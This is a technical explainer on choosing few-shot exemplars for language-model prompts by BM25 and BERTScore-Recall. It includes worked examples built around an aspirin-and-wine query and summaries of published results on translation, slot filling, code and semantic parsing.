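# Choosing Few-Shot Exemplars by BM25, BERTScore or BLEURT

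## What exemplars are and how they are picked for each query

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to do a task from instructions or solved examples in its prompt, with no change to the model's weights. A solved example, consisting of an input and its output, is called an exemplar; many papers say "demonstration" or "in-context example" instead. *The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a prompt with "Night: Noche" on one line and an unfinished "Morning:" on the next. The prompt doesn't mention Spanish or translation, but one exemplar is enough to specify the task. The report adds that the word "learn" can mislead, because the model may already have the skill from its training data, in which case the exemplar only indicates which skill to use.

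The method became well known through GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters that OpenAI built in 2020. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested the model with no exemplars (zero-shot), with one (one-shot), and with as many as would fit into the prompt, typically 10 to 100 (few-shot). On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, accuracy rose from 14.6% zero-shot to 23.0% one-shot and 29.9% few-shot. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, it rose from 64.3% zero-shot to 71.2% few-shot. How much exemplars help therefore depends a good deal on the task. The number of exemplars to include, k, is a separate question from which ones to include.

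### One set for all queries, or a new set for each

The simplest method is to choose k exemplars once and put them before every query, the new input that the model must answer. Early work mostly did this, using exemplars that researchers wrote by hand or drew at random from the training data, according to the survey *In-context Learning with Retrieved Demonstrations for Language Models* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024). *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) still uses fixed sets throughout, with 100, 200 or 300 exemplars in the prompt.

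A fixed set of exemplars takes little compute and is probably good enough when the queries are all alike. When the queries vary a lot, many will get exemplars that have little to do with them. Dynamic selection chooses a new set for each query. Brown and colleagues drew new exemplars for every test item, but they drew them at random, which did not make them any more similar to the query. The methods in this report instead rank candidate exemplars by their similarity to the query.

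One reason for picking exemplars for each query was that accuracy with random exemplars depended a lot on which ones were drawn. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, tested GPT-3 with five random sets of exemplars on judging whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. Accuracy was 95.8% with the best set and 86.9% with the worst.

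### From pool to answer

Suppose the query is "Is it safe to take aspirin with wine?" The pool, meaning the collection of solved examples to choose from, holds four questions, each with a correct answer attached:

- A: "Is it safe to take the ladder down in wind?"
- B: "Can I drink alcohol while on painkillers?"
- C: "Is it safe to take aspirin with ibuprofen?"
- D: "Which wine goes with fish?"

A shares much of the query's wording but is about an unrelated topic. B shares no words with the query but is about nearly the same thing, since aspirin is a painkiller and wine contains alcohol. C matches the query except for the last word, which is a second drug instead of wine. D also mentions wine. A person asked to pick two would probably choose B and C, but a metric may well select a different pair.

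The query is x, and the pool is a set of n pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), where xᵢ is the input of candidate i and yᵢ is its output. A selection metric s gives each candidate a score s(x, xᵢ), and the k candidates with the highest scores go into the prompt.

Most researchers use the task's whole training set as the pool of candidate exemplars. Luo and colleagues also list pools that mix several tasks, pools borrowed from a related task (English questions paired with database commands, for use with Chinese questions), and pools in which a language model wrote the answers and a filter kept those the model gave consistently. Pool size matters more for dynamic selection than for random choice, as one would expect, since a larger pool is more likely to contain something close to any given query. When Liu and colleagues enlarged their pool from 1,000 to 70,000 questions, accuracy rose with similar exemplars but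 hardly changed with random ones.

Most methods score a candidate exemplar by comparing its input xᵢ with the query's input x. They leave its output yᵢ out of the score because the model has not yet produced an output for the query to compare it with. *Gradient-free Task-Conditioned Retrieval for On-Device In-Context Learning* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts comparing only inputs as a weakness of both BM25 and ordinary embedding similarity, because a good exemplar should also reflect how outputs follow from inputs in the task at hand. Its method uses the pool's outputs to build an index before any query arrives, and afterwards needs only x.

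Another approach is to train the selector. Researchers take data with known answers, put one candidate at a time into the prompt, and record how probable the correct answer becomes under a language model. The selector then learns to rank helpful candidates above unhelpful ones. This method targets more directly whether an exemplar helps the model answer correctly, but it requires many model calls and a training run, which an off-the-shelf formula does not.

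Taking the top k candidates by score is fast, but each is chosen without regard to the others. If the pool held three rewordings of C, all three could be selected and B left out. One remedy is set-level selection, which chooses exemplars for what they cover together.

There is no agreed convention on whether the most similar exemplar should come first or last. *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge* (2026) puts it first and includes the reverse order as a check. Liu and colleagues also put it first by default. In their tests, the reverse order scored slightly higher on Natural Questions (42.8 against 41.6, with three random orders in between) and slightly lower on two other question sets. They concluded that order had no significant effect on their method.

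Other experiments found much larger effects. In *OptiSeq* (2025), trying every order of three exemplars changed accuracy by about 12 percentage points on generating sequences of software calls and about 17 on text classification. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten sets of exemplars in ten orders each, on models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters and on GPT-5-nano. Reordering a set shifted accuracy by a standard deviation of 0.0197 on average, and swapping the set for another shifted it by 0.0225, only about 14% more. The disagreement between studies may come partly from how the sets were chosen. Li and colleagues did not pick theirs by similarity to the query, and Luo and colleagues cite evidence that models become less sensitive to order when the exemplars match the query. Still, a comparison of two selection metrics should use the same ordering rule for both, or differences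 in order may affect the result.

**The template, the answer and the grade.** A template turns the chosen pairs into text. A common one prints "Q:" before each input and "A:" before each output, then ends with the query and a bare "A:" for the model to complete. Leaving out such labels, the prompt is the string

x₁ y₁ x₂ y₂ … xₖ yₖ x

and the model generates a continuation. Grading comes last: a program or a person compares the continuation with a reference answer, a correct answer that the model did not get to see.

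### Cosine similarity

The usual choice for s is the cosine similarity of sentence embeddings. A sentence encoder is a neural network that turns a text into an embedding, a list of a few hundred numbers or more, in such a way that texts with similar meanings tend to get lists that lie close together. For two embeddings u and v,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the products. The bottom multiplies the lengths of the two lists, treated as arrows in space, and dividing by it means that only their directions count. The result is 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for arrows at right angles, and −1 for opposite ones. For the made-up embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), the products add up to 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. Doubling the first embedding to (6, 8) leaves the cosine at 0.96.

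In practice, one encodes the whole pool in advance, so the encoder only has to process the query when it arrives, and the rest is arithmetic. The main advantage over counting words is that a good encoder should place B close to the aspirin question even though they share no words. The drawback is that the encoder reduces the whole question to one point, so the score doesn't show which part of the query an exemplar matched. *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning* (2025) objects that the ranking also ignores what the language model has already learned, so an exemplar can be very similar to the query and still add nothing.

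### Where the method came from

Liu and colleagues introduced the method of picking exemplars for GPT-3 by nearest neighbours in embedding space. They posted their paper in January 2021 and published it at a workshop in May 2022. In a rough first test on 100 questions from Natural Questions, they filled the prompt with either the 10 nearest or the 10 farthest questions in the training set. GPT-3 got 46% right with the nearest and 31% with the farthest.

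Their main experiments compared nearest neighbours with random exemplars at equal k. They used a general-purpose encoder, RoBERTa, and also versions of it with further training, among them one trained on judging how the meanings of two sentences relate. (They measured closeness by straight-line distance for the plain encoder and by cosine for that further-trained version.)

| Task and score | Random | Nearest, plain encoder | Nearest, encoder trained on sentence pairs |
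|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews, accuracy | 87.95 | 91.99 | 90.20 |
| ToTTo, describing tables, BLEU (word overlap) | 28.4 | 40.3 | 38.1 |
| Natural Questions, exact match | 28.6 | 40.0 | 41.6 |
| Web Questions, exact match | 41.0 | 47.7 | 50.2 |
| TriviaQA, exact match | 59.2 | 57.5 | 62.4 |

Similar exemplars beat random ones in nine of the ten comparisons. The exception was TriviaQA with the plain encoder. The extra training helped on all three question sets and hurt on the other two tasks, so the best measure of similarity depended on the task, even within one family of encoders.

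Liu and colleagues tested whether the neighbours simply contained the answers by copying the nearest neighbour's answer without using GPT-3. This scored only 24.0 on Natural Questions. Some exemplars supplied useful facts, but others seem to have helped by showing what kind of answer the question called for. For example, when asked where the Dewey decimal system came from, GPT-3 answered "the Library of Congress" with random exemplars. It answered "Melvil Dewey" when the exemplars were neighbouring questions about where the alphabet or the name "Jack Russell" came from.

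GPT-3 had room for only 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) and was not trained to follow instructions, so the size of these gains is a poor guide to what a current model would show. *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2* (Nanyonga, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller difference when a 1.7-billion-parameter model extracted events, hazards and other safety concepts from 300 accident reports. It compared four fixed exemplars with the four most similar to each query, measured by cosine similarity on the report text alone. Similar exemplars raised the main accuracy score (F1, which penalises both missed and spurious concepts) by 0.75 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.92 to 2.40, so the true difference could be zero. With similar exemplars, more of the model's quotations were word-for-word from the report (59.45% against 54.02%), but fewer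 of its outputs met all the format requirements (33.3% against 42.7%). However, the pool held only 12 exemplars and each prompt used a third of them, so there was very little to select from.

A more basic problem is also that even a correct exemplar need not improve the model's answers. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) define an exemplar's utility as the model's expected error without it minus the expected error with it, so a useful exemplar has positive utility. They rewrote some of the exemplars in 32-exemplar sentiment prompts, for instance from "I can say" to "I can't say" that a film is wonderful, and changed the labels to match. Although every exemplar was still correct, accuracy on ordinary sentences fell, in some cases below the model's accuracy with no exemplars. A selector ought to maximise utility, but measuring it requires running the model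 on questions with known answers, so the score s(x, xᵢ) serves as a substitute that is easier to compute.

### Selecting and grading are different jobs

A similarity metric can be used before the model runs, as a selection metric that compares the query with the input of a candidate exemplar. It can also be used afterwards, as an evaluation metric that compares the model's answer with the reference answer.

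Search engines use BM25 to rank documents by the words they share with a query, so ranking a pool of exemplars is close to its original use. BERTScore and BLEURT were built to grade generated text. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) introduced BERTScore, which matches words by their meaning in context, and checked how well its scores agreed with human judgments of the outputs of 363 translation and image-captioning systems. BLEURT is a neural model trained on human ratings to score text.

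Using BERTScore or BLEURT for selection means giving it a pair of texts it was not designed to compare. In the aspirin example, BERTScore as a selector would compare two questions, the query and B. A high score would mean that the exemplar resembles the query. As a grader, it would compare the model's answer about aspirin and wine with the reference answer, and a high score would mean that those two are similar. An experiment may use the same metric for both, so a reported "higher BERTScore" is ambiguous unless the reader knows which two texts were compared.

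## BM25: picking exemplars by shared words

BM25 scores an exemplar by the words it shares with the query, and rare words count for more than common ones. Stephen Robertson and colleagues developed it in the 1990s for Okapi, a search system at City University in London ("BM" stands for "best matching"). To pick exemplars, one treats each exemplar's input as a document, and the rest of the method stays the same.

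### The formula

For a query x and an exemplar input xᵢ, the score is

BM25(x, xᵢ) = Σ IDF(w) · f(w) · (k₁ + 1) / (f(w) + k₁ · (1 − b + b · L / L̄))

The sum runs over the words w of the query. Here f(w) is the number of times w occurs in the exemplar, L is the exemplar's length in words, and L̄ is the average length in the pool. A query word that the exemplar lacks has f(w) = 0 and adds nothing to the sum. The user chooses k₁ and b in advance, and k₁ is unrelated to k, the number of exemplars.

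IDF, or inverse document frequency, is the weight for rarity:

IDF(w) = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

Here N is the number of exemplars in the pool and n is the number that contain w. In a pool of 10,000, a word that occurs in half the exemplars gets a weight of 0.69, and a word that occurs in 50 gets 5.29. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent*, point out that this version, from the search library Lucene, never gives a negative weight. The older version leaves out the "1 +" and gives negative weights to words that occur in more than half the pool.

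The fraction after the IDF limits how much a repeated word adds to the score. With k₁ = 1.5 and an exemplar of average length, one occurrence of a word multiplies its IDF by 1, two occurrences by 1.43, and ten by 2.17. The multiplier levels off below 2.5, an effect called saturation. Saturation hardly matters in a pool of short questions, where most words occur once, but it does matter in a pool of code, where one variable name may appear twenty times.

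The last part, with b, corrects for length. A long exemplar will match more of any query by chance, so lowering its score seems reasonable. But an exemplar may be long because it contains more information, and then the correction is unwarranted. Setting b = 0 ignores length, b = 1 corrects for it fully, and most people choose a value in between.

The theory behind BM25 doesn't determine the values of k₁ and b. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) gives k₁ = 1.5 and b = 0.75 as the defaults. Lù (2024), in *BM25S*, compared settings on a suite of search collections, scoring each out of 100 by how near the top it ranked the relevant documents. The average was 39.7 with those defaults and 41.1 with k₁ = 0.9 and b = 0.4. Scores on individual collections changed much more. The second setting raised the score from 48.1 to 63.8 on a fact-checking collection and lowered it from 49.3 to 40.8 on a collection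 of arguments. So it's probably worth trying a few settings on one's own data.

### The aspirin question worked by hand

The query is "Is it safe to take aspirin with wine?" and the pool holds the four questions from the previous section, which have 10, 7, 8 and 5 words, an average of 7.5. "Aspirin" and "wine" each occur in one of the four questions, so each has an IDF of ln(1 + 3.5/1.5) = 1.204. The other six query words each occur in two questions, so each has an IDF of ln(1 + 2.5/2.5) = 0.693.

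No query word occurs more than once in any question, so the rest of the formula reduces to one multiplier per question. For C, the multiplier is 2.5 / (1 + 1.5 × (0.25 + 0.75 × 8/7.5)) = 0.971.

| Exemplar | Shared words | Sum of IDFs | Multiplier | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C: aspirin with ibuprofen | is, it, safe, to, take, aspirin, with | 5.363 | 0.971 | 5.21 |
| A: the ladder in wind | is, it, safe, to, take | 3.466 | 0.870 | 3.01 |
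| D: wine with fish | wine, with | 1.897 | 1.176 | 2.23 |
| B: alcohol and painkillers | none | 0 | 1.031 | 0 |

At k = 2, BM25 therefore puts the ibuprofen question and the ladder question into the prompt. It leaves out B, the closest in meaning. (Some papers, Yang and colleagues' among them, drop the factor k₁ + 1 from the formula. Every score is then 2.5 times smaller and the ranking is the same.)

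Part of the error comes from the pool being so small that "it" looks as rare as "safe". Suppose the pool instead holds 10,000 health questions with the same average length, and that "is", "it", "to" and "with" each occur in half of them, "safe" and "take" in 1,000 each, and "aspirin" and "wine" in 50 each. The scores become 12.30 for C, 7.04 for D and 5.81 for A, so the ladder question drops below the one about wine and fish. B still scores 0, and any question containing "is" would rank above it.

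### TF-IDF, the simpler relative

Many studies use TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) instead of BM25. TF-IDF multiplies the number of times a word occurs by a rarity weight, usually ln(N/n), so a word that occurs ten times counts ten times as much as it would if it occurred once. *How Can AI Find My Model?* (2026) describes BM25 as TF-IDF with saturation and length correction added.

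A common way to use TF-IDF is to turn each text into a list with one number for each vocabulary word, then compare the lists by cosine. On the aspirin pool this gives C 0.71, D 0.32, A 0.27 and B 0, so the second choice differs from BM25's. This happens because the cosine also depends on words in the exemplar that the query lacks, and A has five of them ("the", "ladder", "down", "in", "wind"). In BM25, those words affect the score only through the exemplar's length. Exemplars described in a paper as chosen "by word overlap" may therefore be quite different depending on the formula.

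### Where shared words are a good guide

Rare words often matter most, such as the name of a drug, a person or a function in a program, or an error code. Yang and colleagues argue that an embedding dilutes specialist jargon, while BM25 gives it a high weight. *FormBench* (2026), a search test on patents for chemical formulations and the like, offers some evidence. On one of its collections, BM25 scored 0.375 and the best embedding model without extra training scored 0.232, on a scale from 0 to 1. However, the test's queries came from the passages to be found, which favours word matching.

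Shared wording also helps when many queries follow a template. The fixed words in "play [song] by [artist]" and "book a table for [number]" indicate the type of request, and useful exemplars are likely to contain the same words.

BM25 needs no training, and a user can see exactly which words produced a match. It can also be very fast. The amount a word adds to an exemplar's score depends only on the pool, so a program can compute these amounts in advance and add up the relevant ones when a query arrives. Lù's program, which works this way, handled about 42 queries per second on a collection built from Natural Questions, compared with 0.1 for the most popular Python package at the time.

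### Where they mislead

B's score of zero is the standard failure of word matching, which misses synonyms and rewordings. *Automated Motif Indexing on the Arabian Nights* (2026) notes the same limitation in its own search for story motifs. Even "painkiller" and "painkillers" count as different words unless the program first reduces words to their stems. In Lù's tests, stemming raised the average search score from 38.4 to 39.7. Removing very common words made almost no difference, presumably because IDF already gives them little weight.

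Yang and colleagues handle missing synonyms by having a language model add likely search terms to each document and to the query, then discard terms too common to help. If the model added "aspirin" and "wine" to the entry for B, BM25 would find B. Their system had the best average in their comparison on ten search benchmarks, but they tested it on finding documents, not picking exemplars.

BM25 also ignores word order, so "Can I take wine after aspirin?" and "Can I take aspirin after wine?" get the same score for any query. Negation has almost no effect either, because adding "not" to an exemplar only makes it one word longer, unless the query also contains "not".

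A German query will match little in an English pool beyond names and numbers. Even when the query and pool are in the same language, BM25 may work better for some languages than others. Lu, Jhajj and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Machine Translation*, translated between English and ten languages that have very little data, such as Efik and Ladin. They used BM25 only when English was the source, because they expected it to work unevenly across the other languages.

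Superficial matches can lower accuracy when the pool comes from a different task. *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge* tested Gemma3-4B, a small model, on logic puzzles with exemplars from another reasoning dataset. Compared with zero-shot, exemplars picked by BM25 lowered accuracy by 19.7 points, while those picked by an embedding model raised it by 2.0. The 27-billion-parameter version gained 6.3 points with BM25 and 10.3 with the embedding model, so the harm seems to depend on the model as well as the metric.

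### Covering the whole sentence in translation

BM25 suits translation because an exemplar that shares a phrase with the query probably also contains a translation of that phrase. But BM25 scores each exemplar separately, so several of the top ones may share the same phrase. *In-context Examples Selection for Machine Translation* (Agrawal, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) gives the German query "Welche Risiken sind mit Poulvac FluFend H5N3 RG verbunden?", which asks about the risks of a product. BM25's top candidates all repeated the product name, and exemplars for "what are the risks associated with" ranked lower.

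Their remedy, which they call R-BM25, re-ranks BM25's top 100 in these steps:

1. List the n-grams of the query, meaning its single words and short runs of consecutive words.
2. For each candidate, compute the share of the query's n-grams that it contains, separately for each length of n-gram, and combine the shares by a geometric mean.
3. Take the candidate with the highest score.
4. Multiply the weight of every n-gram it covered by 0.1, then go back to step 2. Stop when no remaining candidate scores above a threshold.

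Counting only single words, C covers seven of the eight words in the aspirin query and comes first. Those seven then count 0.1 each and "wine" still counts 1, for a total of 1.7. D now scores 1.1/1.7 = 0.65 and A scores 0.5/1.7 = 0.29, so D comes second. B still scores zero because the method depends on shared words and B has none.

Agrawal and colleagues tested it with XGLM, a multilingual model with 7.5 billion parameters, on news translation between English and German and between English and Russian. The table shows average BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The fixed exemplars are those that gave the best translations on separate development data.

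| How exemplars were chosen | 1 exemplar | 16 exemplars |
|---|---|---|
| Random | not reported | 27.95 |
| Fixed, best on development data | 27.75 | 28.28 |
| BM25 | 22.76 | 29.68 |
| R-BM25 | 24.49 | 30.10 |

With 16 exemplars, most of the gain over random choice came from BM25, and re-ranking added only 0.42. With a single exemplar, a good fixed one beat the one BM25 retrieved, with or without re-ranking, by several points. The retrieved exemplar may well have a poor or noisy translation, and the model has no other example to work out the task from.

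The gains were much larger on specialised texts. Sixteen R-BM25 exemplars scored 56.43 on medical text and 59.57 on law, against 32.65 and 33.68 for sixteen fixed ones, though this comparison doesn't separate the effect of re-ranking from that of BM25. On the Koran the gain was only about 2 points. The nearest exemplars there resembled the query as closely as they did in the medical data, but their translations had little in common with the reference translation. Choosing exemplars that share words with the query seems to help mainly when their translations also share words with the reference.

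XGLM is an old and fairly weak model, so these numbers are mostly of historical interest, but people still use the approach. *SCOI* (2024), a method for choosing translation exemplars, starts from BM25's top 100 and uses R-BM25 as a baseline. Lu and colleagues found that, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 50 exemplars picked by plain BM25 did about as well as 250 random ones.

### Spoken requests

*Leveraging Information Retrieval to Enhance Spoken Language Understanding Prompts in Few-Shot Learning* (Lepagnol, Ghannay and colleagues, Interspeech 2025) reports one of the clearest results for BM25. The task was slot filling, which means extracting labelled details from a request. From "What is the weather like in Abu Dhabi tomorrow?", the model should extract the location "Abu Dhabi" and the date "tomorrow". The model was Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B, with ten exemplars in each prompt.

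They compared BM25 with random choice, with random choice among requests of the same intent (such as asking for the weather), and with ColBERT, a neural search model that compares words by their embeddings in context. They reported F1 scores on four datasets: ATIS (air travel), MEDIA (hotel bookings, in French), and SLURP and SNIPS (both requests to voice assistants).

| Selection | ATIS | MEDIA | SLURP | SNIPS | Mean |
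|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 68.24 | 26.55 | 15.20 | 43.73 | 38.43 |
| Same intent | 72.37 | 34.78 | 35.72 | 78.03 | 55.23 |
| ColBERT | 83.57 | 45.23 | 24.02 | 70.11 | 55.73 |
| BM25 | 86.63 | 55.56 | 43.87 | 84.38 | 67.61 |
| BM25, then same intent | 85.11 | 60.78 | 46.14 | 85.21 | 69.31 |

BM25 raised the mean by 29 points over random choice with the same number of exemplars. Five BM25 exemplars also beat 100 random ones on every dataset, so the prompt could be much shorter. BM25 probably did better because the model needs examples that use the right labels. About 90% of BM25's prompts contained the slot types the query required, compared with 60 to 81% of ColBERT's.

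This is strong evidence for requests with a lot of repeated phrasing, but it comes from one model and one prompt template. Lepagnol and colleagues also warn that the model may have seen ATIS and SNIPS in training. Models trained on the full datasets still did better, scoring 97.23 on ATIS and 78.19 on SLURP.

### Computer code

Code is full of exact names, so BM25 should do well there, and several studies prefer it. In *Automatic Semantic Augmentation of Language Model Prompts (for Code Summarization)*, Ahmed, Pai and colleagues (2024) had the model code-davinci-002 write one-line descriptions of functions. Replacing three random exemplars with three chosen by BM25 raised BLEU from 19.87 to 22.87 for Java and from 20.66 to 21.78 for Python. They cite evidence that people reliably notice only gains of 2 points or more, so people may not notice the Python gain. They chose BM25 because Nashid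 and colleagues had found that it worked best among several retrieval methods.

*Evaluating the Effectiveness and Efficiency of Demonstration Retrievers in RAG* (2024) also found that BM25 beat every embedding method it tested on three tasks: writing programs, describing code changes and writing test assertions. The variant BM25L, which penalizes long texts less, came last and produced the longest prompts. BM25 took about 2 milliseconds per query on the first task but nearly 240 on each of the others, so its speed depends on the pool and the software. *AceCoder* (2023) re-ranks BM25's results by n-gram coverage, much as Agrawal and colleagues do for translation.

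The exception is *Do Current Language Models Support Code Intelligence for R Programming Language?* (2024), in which most scores for writing R code fell to zero when BM25 picked the exemplars. With three exemplars, the model StarCoder2-7B scored 0 with BM25, 12.42 with embeddings, and 22.4 with the same simple R function in every prompt. The retrieved code shared words with the task but often had a different style or purpose, and some of it was too long for the models to use well.

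## BERTScore: picking exemplars by matching words in context

BM25 gives question B a score of zero because B shares no words with the aspirin query. BERTScore measures how similar two words are instead of testing whether they are identical. The two methods otherwise have much in common. *A model and package for German ColBERT* (2025) makes this point about ColBERT, the neural search model from the spoken-request experiment, which also adds up the best matches between words. If identical words had a similarity of 1 and all other pairs had 0, the sum would be a form of keyword matching.

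Zhang and colleagues built BERTScore because word matching gave misleading scores to translations. The older metric BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars" when the reference is "people like foreign cars".

### Embeddings of words in context

BERTScore uses an embedding for each token, whereas the sentence encoders described earlier produce one for the whole text. The token embeddings come from an encoder such as BERT, a neural network that Google released in 2018. BERT splits unfamiliar words into common pieces, so a drug name may become several tokens.

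The encoder passes the tokens through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's embedding with information from the other tokens, so the final embedding depends on the whole sentence. BERT learned to do this by predicting hidden words in text from the words around them.

The same word therefore gets different embeddings in different sentences. "Take" in "take aspirin" should be close to "drink" or "swallow", but "take" in "take the ladder down" should not. In B, "on painkillers" means taking them, so a good encoder should place that "on" fairly near the query's "take". BM25 treats the two uses of "take" as the same word, and "on" and "take" as unrelated.

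### The formula

BERTScore compares a reference text with a candidate text in four steps:

1. Run the encoder on each text to get one embedding per token.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between every token of the reference and every token of the candidate.
3. For each token, keep only its highest similarity to any token in the other text.
4. Average these best matches.

If the reference has tokens r₁ … rₘ and the candidate has tokens c₁ … cₙ, the average over the reference's tokens is called recall and the average over the candidate's tokens is called precision:

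Recall = (1/m) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(rᵢ, cⱼ)

Precision = (1/n) Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(rᵢ, cⱼ)

F1 = 2 · Precision · Recall / (Precision + Recall)

Recall is low when the candidate lacks something in the reference, and precision is low when the candidate contains something not in the reference. F1 is their harmonic mean, which lies closer to the lower score.

Several tokens may have the same best match. A stricter method would divide the matches among the tokens so that the overall match is as close as possible. Zhang and colleagues compared the two methods on translations into English from seven languages, and the simpler one agreed better with human ratings for six of them.

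BERTScore can also weight tokens by rarity, as BM25 does. The weight of a token w is idf(w) = −ln(n/M), where M is the number of reference texts and n is the number that contain w. BERTScore then multiplies each token's best-match similarity by the token's weight and divides the total by the sum of the weights instead of the number of tokens.

### The aspirin question against B

The table omits most short function words to save space. The similarities are invented for illustration. The query is the reference and B is the candidate.

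| Query word | can | drink | alcohol | on | painkillers | Best in row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| take | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| aspirin | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| wine | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Best in column | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.85 | |

Recall is (0.50 + 0.65 + 0.85 + 0.80) / 4 = 0.70. Precision is (0.50 + 0.60 + 0.80 + 0.65 + 0.85) / 5 = 0.68, and F1 is 0.69. B scores well because "aspirin" closely matches "painkillers" and "wine" closely matches "alcohol".

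The ladder question, A, might have best matches of 0.90 for "safe", 0.60 for "take" (used in a different sense) and 0.25 each for "aspirin" and "wine". Its recall would be 0.50, below B's. However, leaving out the function words favours B, because A contains "is", "it" and "to" exactly. If all eight query words counted equally, A's recall could equal or exceed B's.

IDF weighting should help here. In the pool of 10,000 health questions from the previous section, "aspirin" and "wine" get a weight of 5.30, while "safe" and "take" get 2.30. With these weights, B's recall on the same four words rises to 0.75 and A's falls to 0.40.

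### The query as reference, the exemplar as candidate

In *Coverage-based Example Selection for In-Context Learning*, Gupta, Gardner and Singh (2023) use BERTScore to select exemplars. They treat the query as the reference and each exemplar's input as the candidate, then rank the pool by recall, a metric they call BERTScore-Recall.

Gupta and colleagues favour recall because they think a useful exemplar demonstrates as many of the query's "salient aspects" as possible, such as the entities it mentions and the reasoning steps it calls for. They score an exemplar by adding up how well it covers each aspect. BM25 fits this description if the aspects are single words. Cosine similarity also fits, though less neatly, if each number in the query's embedding counts as an aspect. Gupta and colleagues use tokens in context instead, because they argue that single words are too small to capture most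 of what matters and that one embedding is too limited.

Recall also doesn't penalise an exemplar for containing extra material. Suppose B also asked about liver damage, adding two words whose best matches in the query have a similarity of only 0.30. If the other similarities stay the same, precision drops from 0.68 to 0.57 and recall remains 0.70. Ignoring the extra material seems reasonable for selection, since an exemplar can cover everything in the query and more. Precision would give a very high score to an exemplar that read only "Is it safe?", because all three words occur in the query, even though it leaves out aspirin and wine.

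BERTScore-Recall divides by the number of query tokens, which is the same for every exemplar scored against a given query, so the division doesn't affect the ranking. Given the same embeddings, unweighted BERTScore-Recall would therefore rank a pool exactly as ColBERT's formula does. The two differ in their encoders, since ColBERT's developers trained theirs for search. BM25 beat ColBERT by a wide margin in the slot-filling experiment, which is a reason for some caution about BERTScore-Recall.

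### Recall, F1 and precision compared

Gupta and colleagues compared the three versions on semantic parsing, which means translating a sentence into a formal command or database query. For example, a request to add a meeting becomes a line of code that specifies the attendee and the date. They used six datasets, some with several training/test splits, for twelve splits in all. Each prompt held eight exemplars, with the most similar one last.

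With Codex, an OpenAI model for code with 175 billion parameters, average accuracy was 61.2% with recall, 60.6% with F1 and 54.3% with precision. They repeated the comparison on other models, using a smaller encoder to compute the scores:

| Model that answered | Recall | F1 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo-2.7B | 34.1 | 33.7 | 31.0 |
| LLaMA-7B | 40.7 | 39.7 | 36.6 |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0 | 45.6 | 40.6 |
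| Cushman (12B) | 51.8 | 50.9 | 45.3 |
| StarCoder (15.5B) | 54.5 | 53.8 | 47.6 |
| Codex, smaller encoder | 60.7 | 59.5 | 53.3 |
| Codex, larger encoder | 61.2 | 60.6 | 54.3 |

Recall came first in every row, but it never led F1 by more than 1.4 points. Its lead over precision was much larger on MTOP, a dataset of requests to a voice assistant, where Codex got 76.8% right with recall and 58.9% with precision.

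F1 did better than recall on some datasets, despite recall's higher average. On the harder split of Overnight, a dataset of database questions, Codex scored 29.6 with F1 and 22.4 with recall. F1 was also slightly ahead on BREAK, where the model divides a question into steps. Recall is therefore a sensible default, but these results don't show that F1 is a bad choice. For grading translations, Zhang and colleagues recommend F1, which was the most reliable version across their tests.

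Half of the twelve splits test whether the model can combine parts that it has seen only separately. Codex averaged 50.9% on these with recall, compared with 71.5% on the ordinary splits. A single exemplar is less likely to contain everything such a query needs, so Gupta and colleagues also developed a version that scores exemplars as a set.

### Does weighting rare words help?

IDF weighting had mixed effects. With the larger encoder, it raised Codex's average from 61.2 to 62.4 but lowered GPT-Neo's from 34.1 to 33.8. Codex gained the most, from 31.5 to 40.9, on a split of calendar requests that combine two kinds of skill. The pool held only 32 exemplars of that combination. Rare words may identify those few exemplars, though Gupta and colleagues don't test this.

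Their paper describes the weighting as "downweighting rare words", but the formula beside that phrase gives rare words more weight, as the original BERTScore does.

A more recent idea is to learn the weights. ColBERT's formula treats every query token as equally informative, so *SmallReason-ColBERT* (2026) leaves the encoder unchanged and trains a 129-parameter add-on to estimate how much each query token should count. Unlike IDF, which uses only how common a word is, a learned weight could also reflect the word's role in the particular query.

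### What it costs to compute

BERTScore-Recall compares every query token with every token in the pool. If the query has L tokens, the pool has T tokens in total and each embedding has d numbers, the computation grows as L × T × d.

For a query of 10 tokens and a pool of 10,000 exemplars with 10 tokens each, BERTScore-Recall computes a million token similarities, while cosine similarity between whole sentences requires only 10,000 comparisons. If the query and the exemplars were all 20 times longer, BERTScore-Recall would compute 400 million similarities, and the whole-sentence method would still require 10,000. BERTScore-Recall also has to store an embedding for every token in the pool instead of one per exemplar.

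Selecting exemplars with BERTScore is often fast enough in practice. With a graphics processor, Gupta and colleagues could select exemplars in tens of milliseconds per query on most of their datasets, much less time than the language model took to generate an answer. On five datasets with longer texts or larger pools, selection took more than a second.

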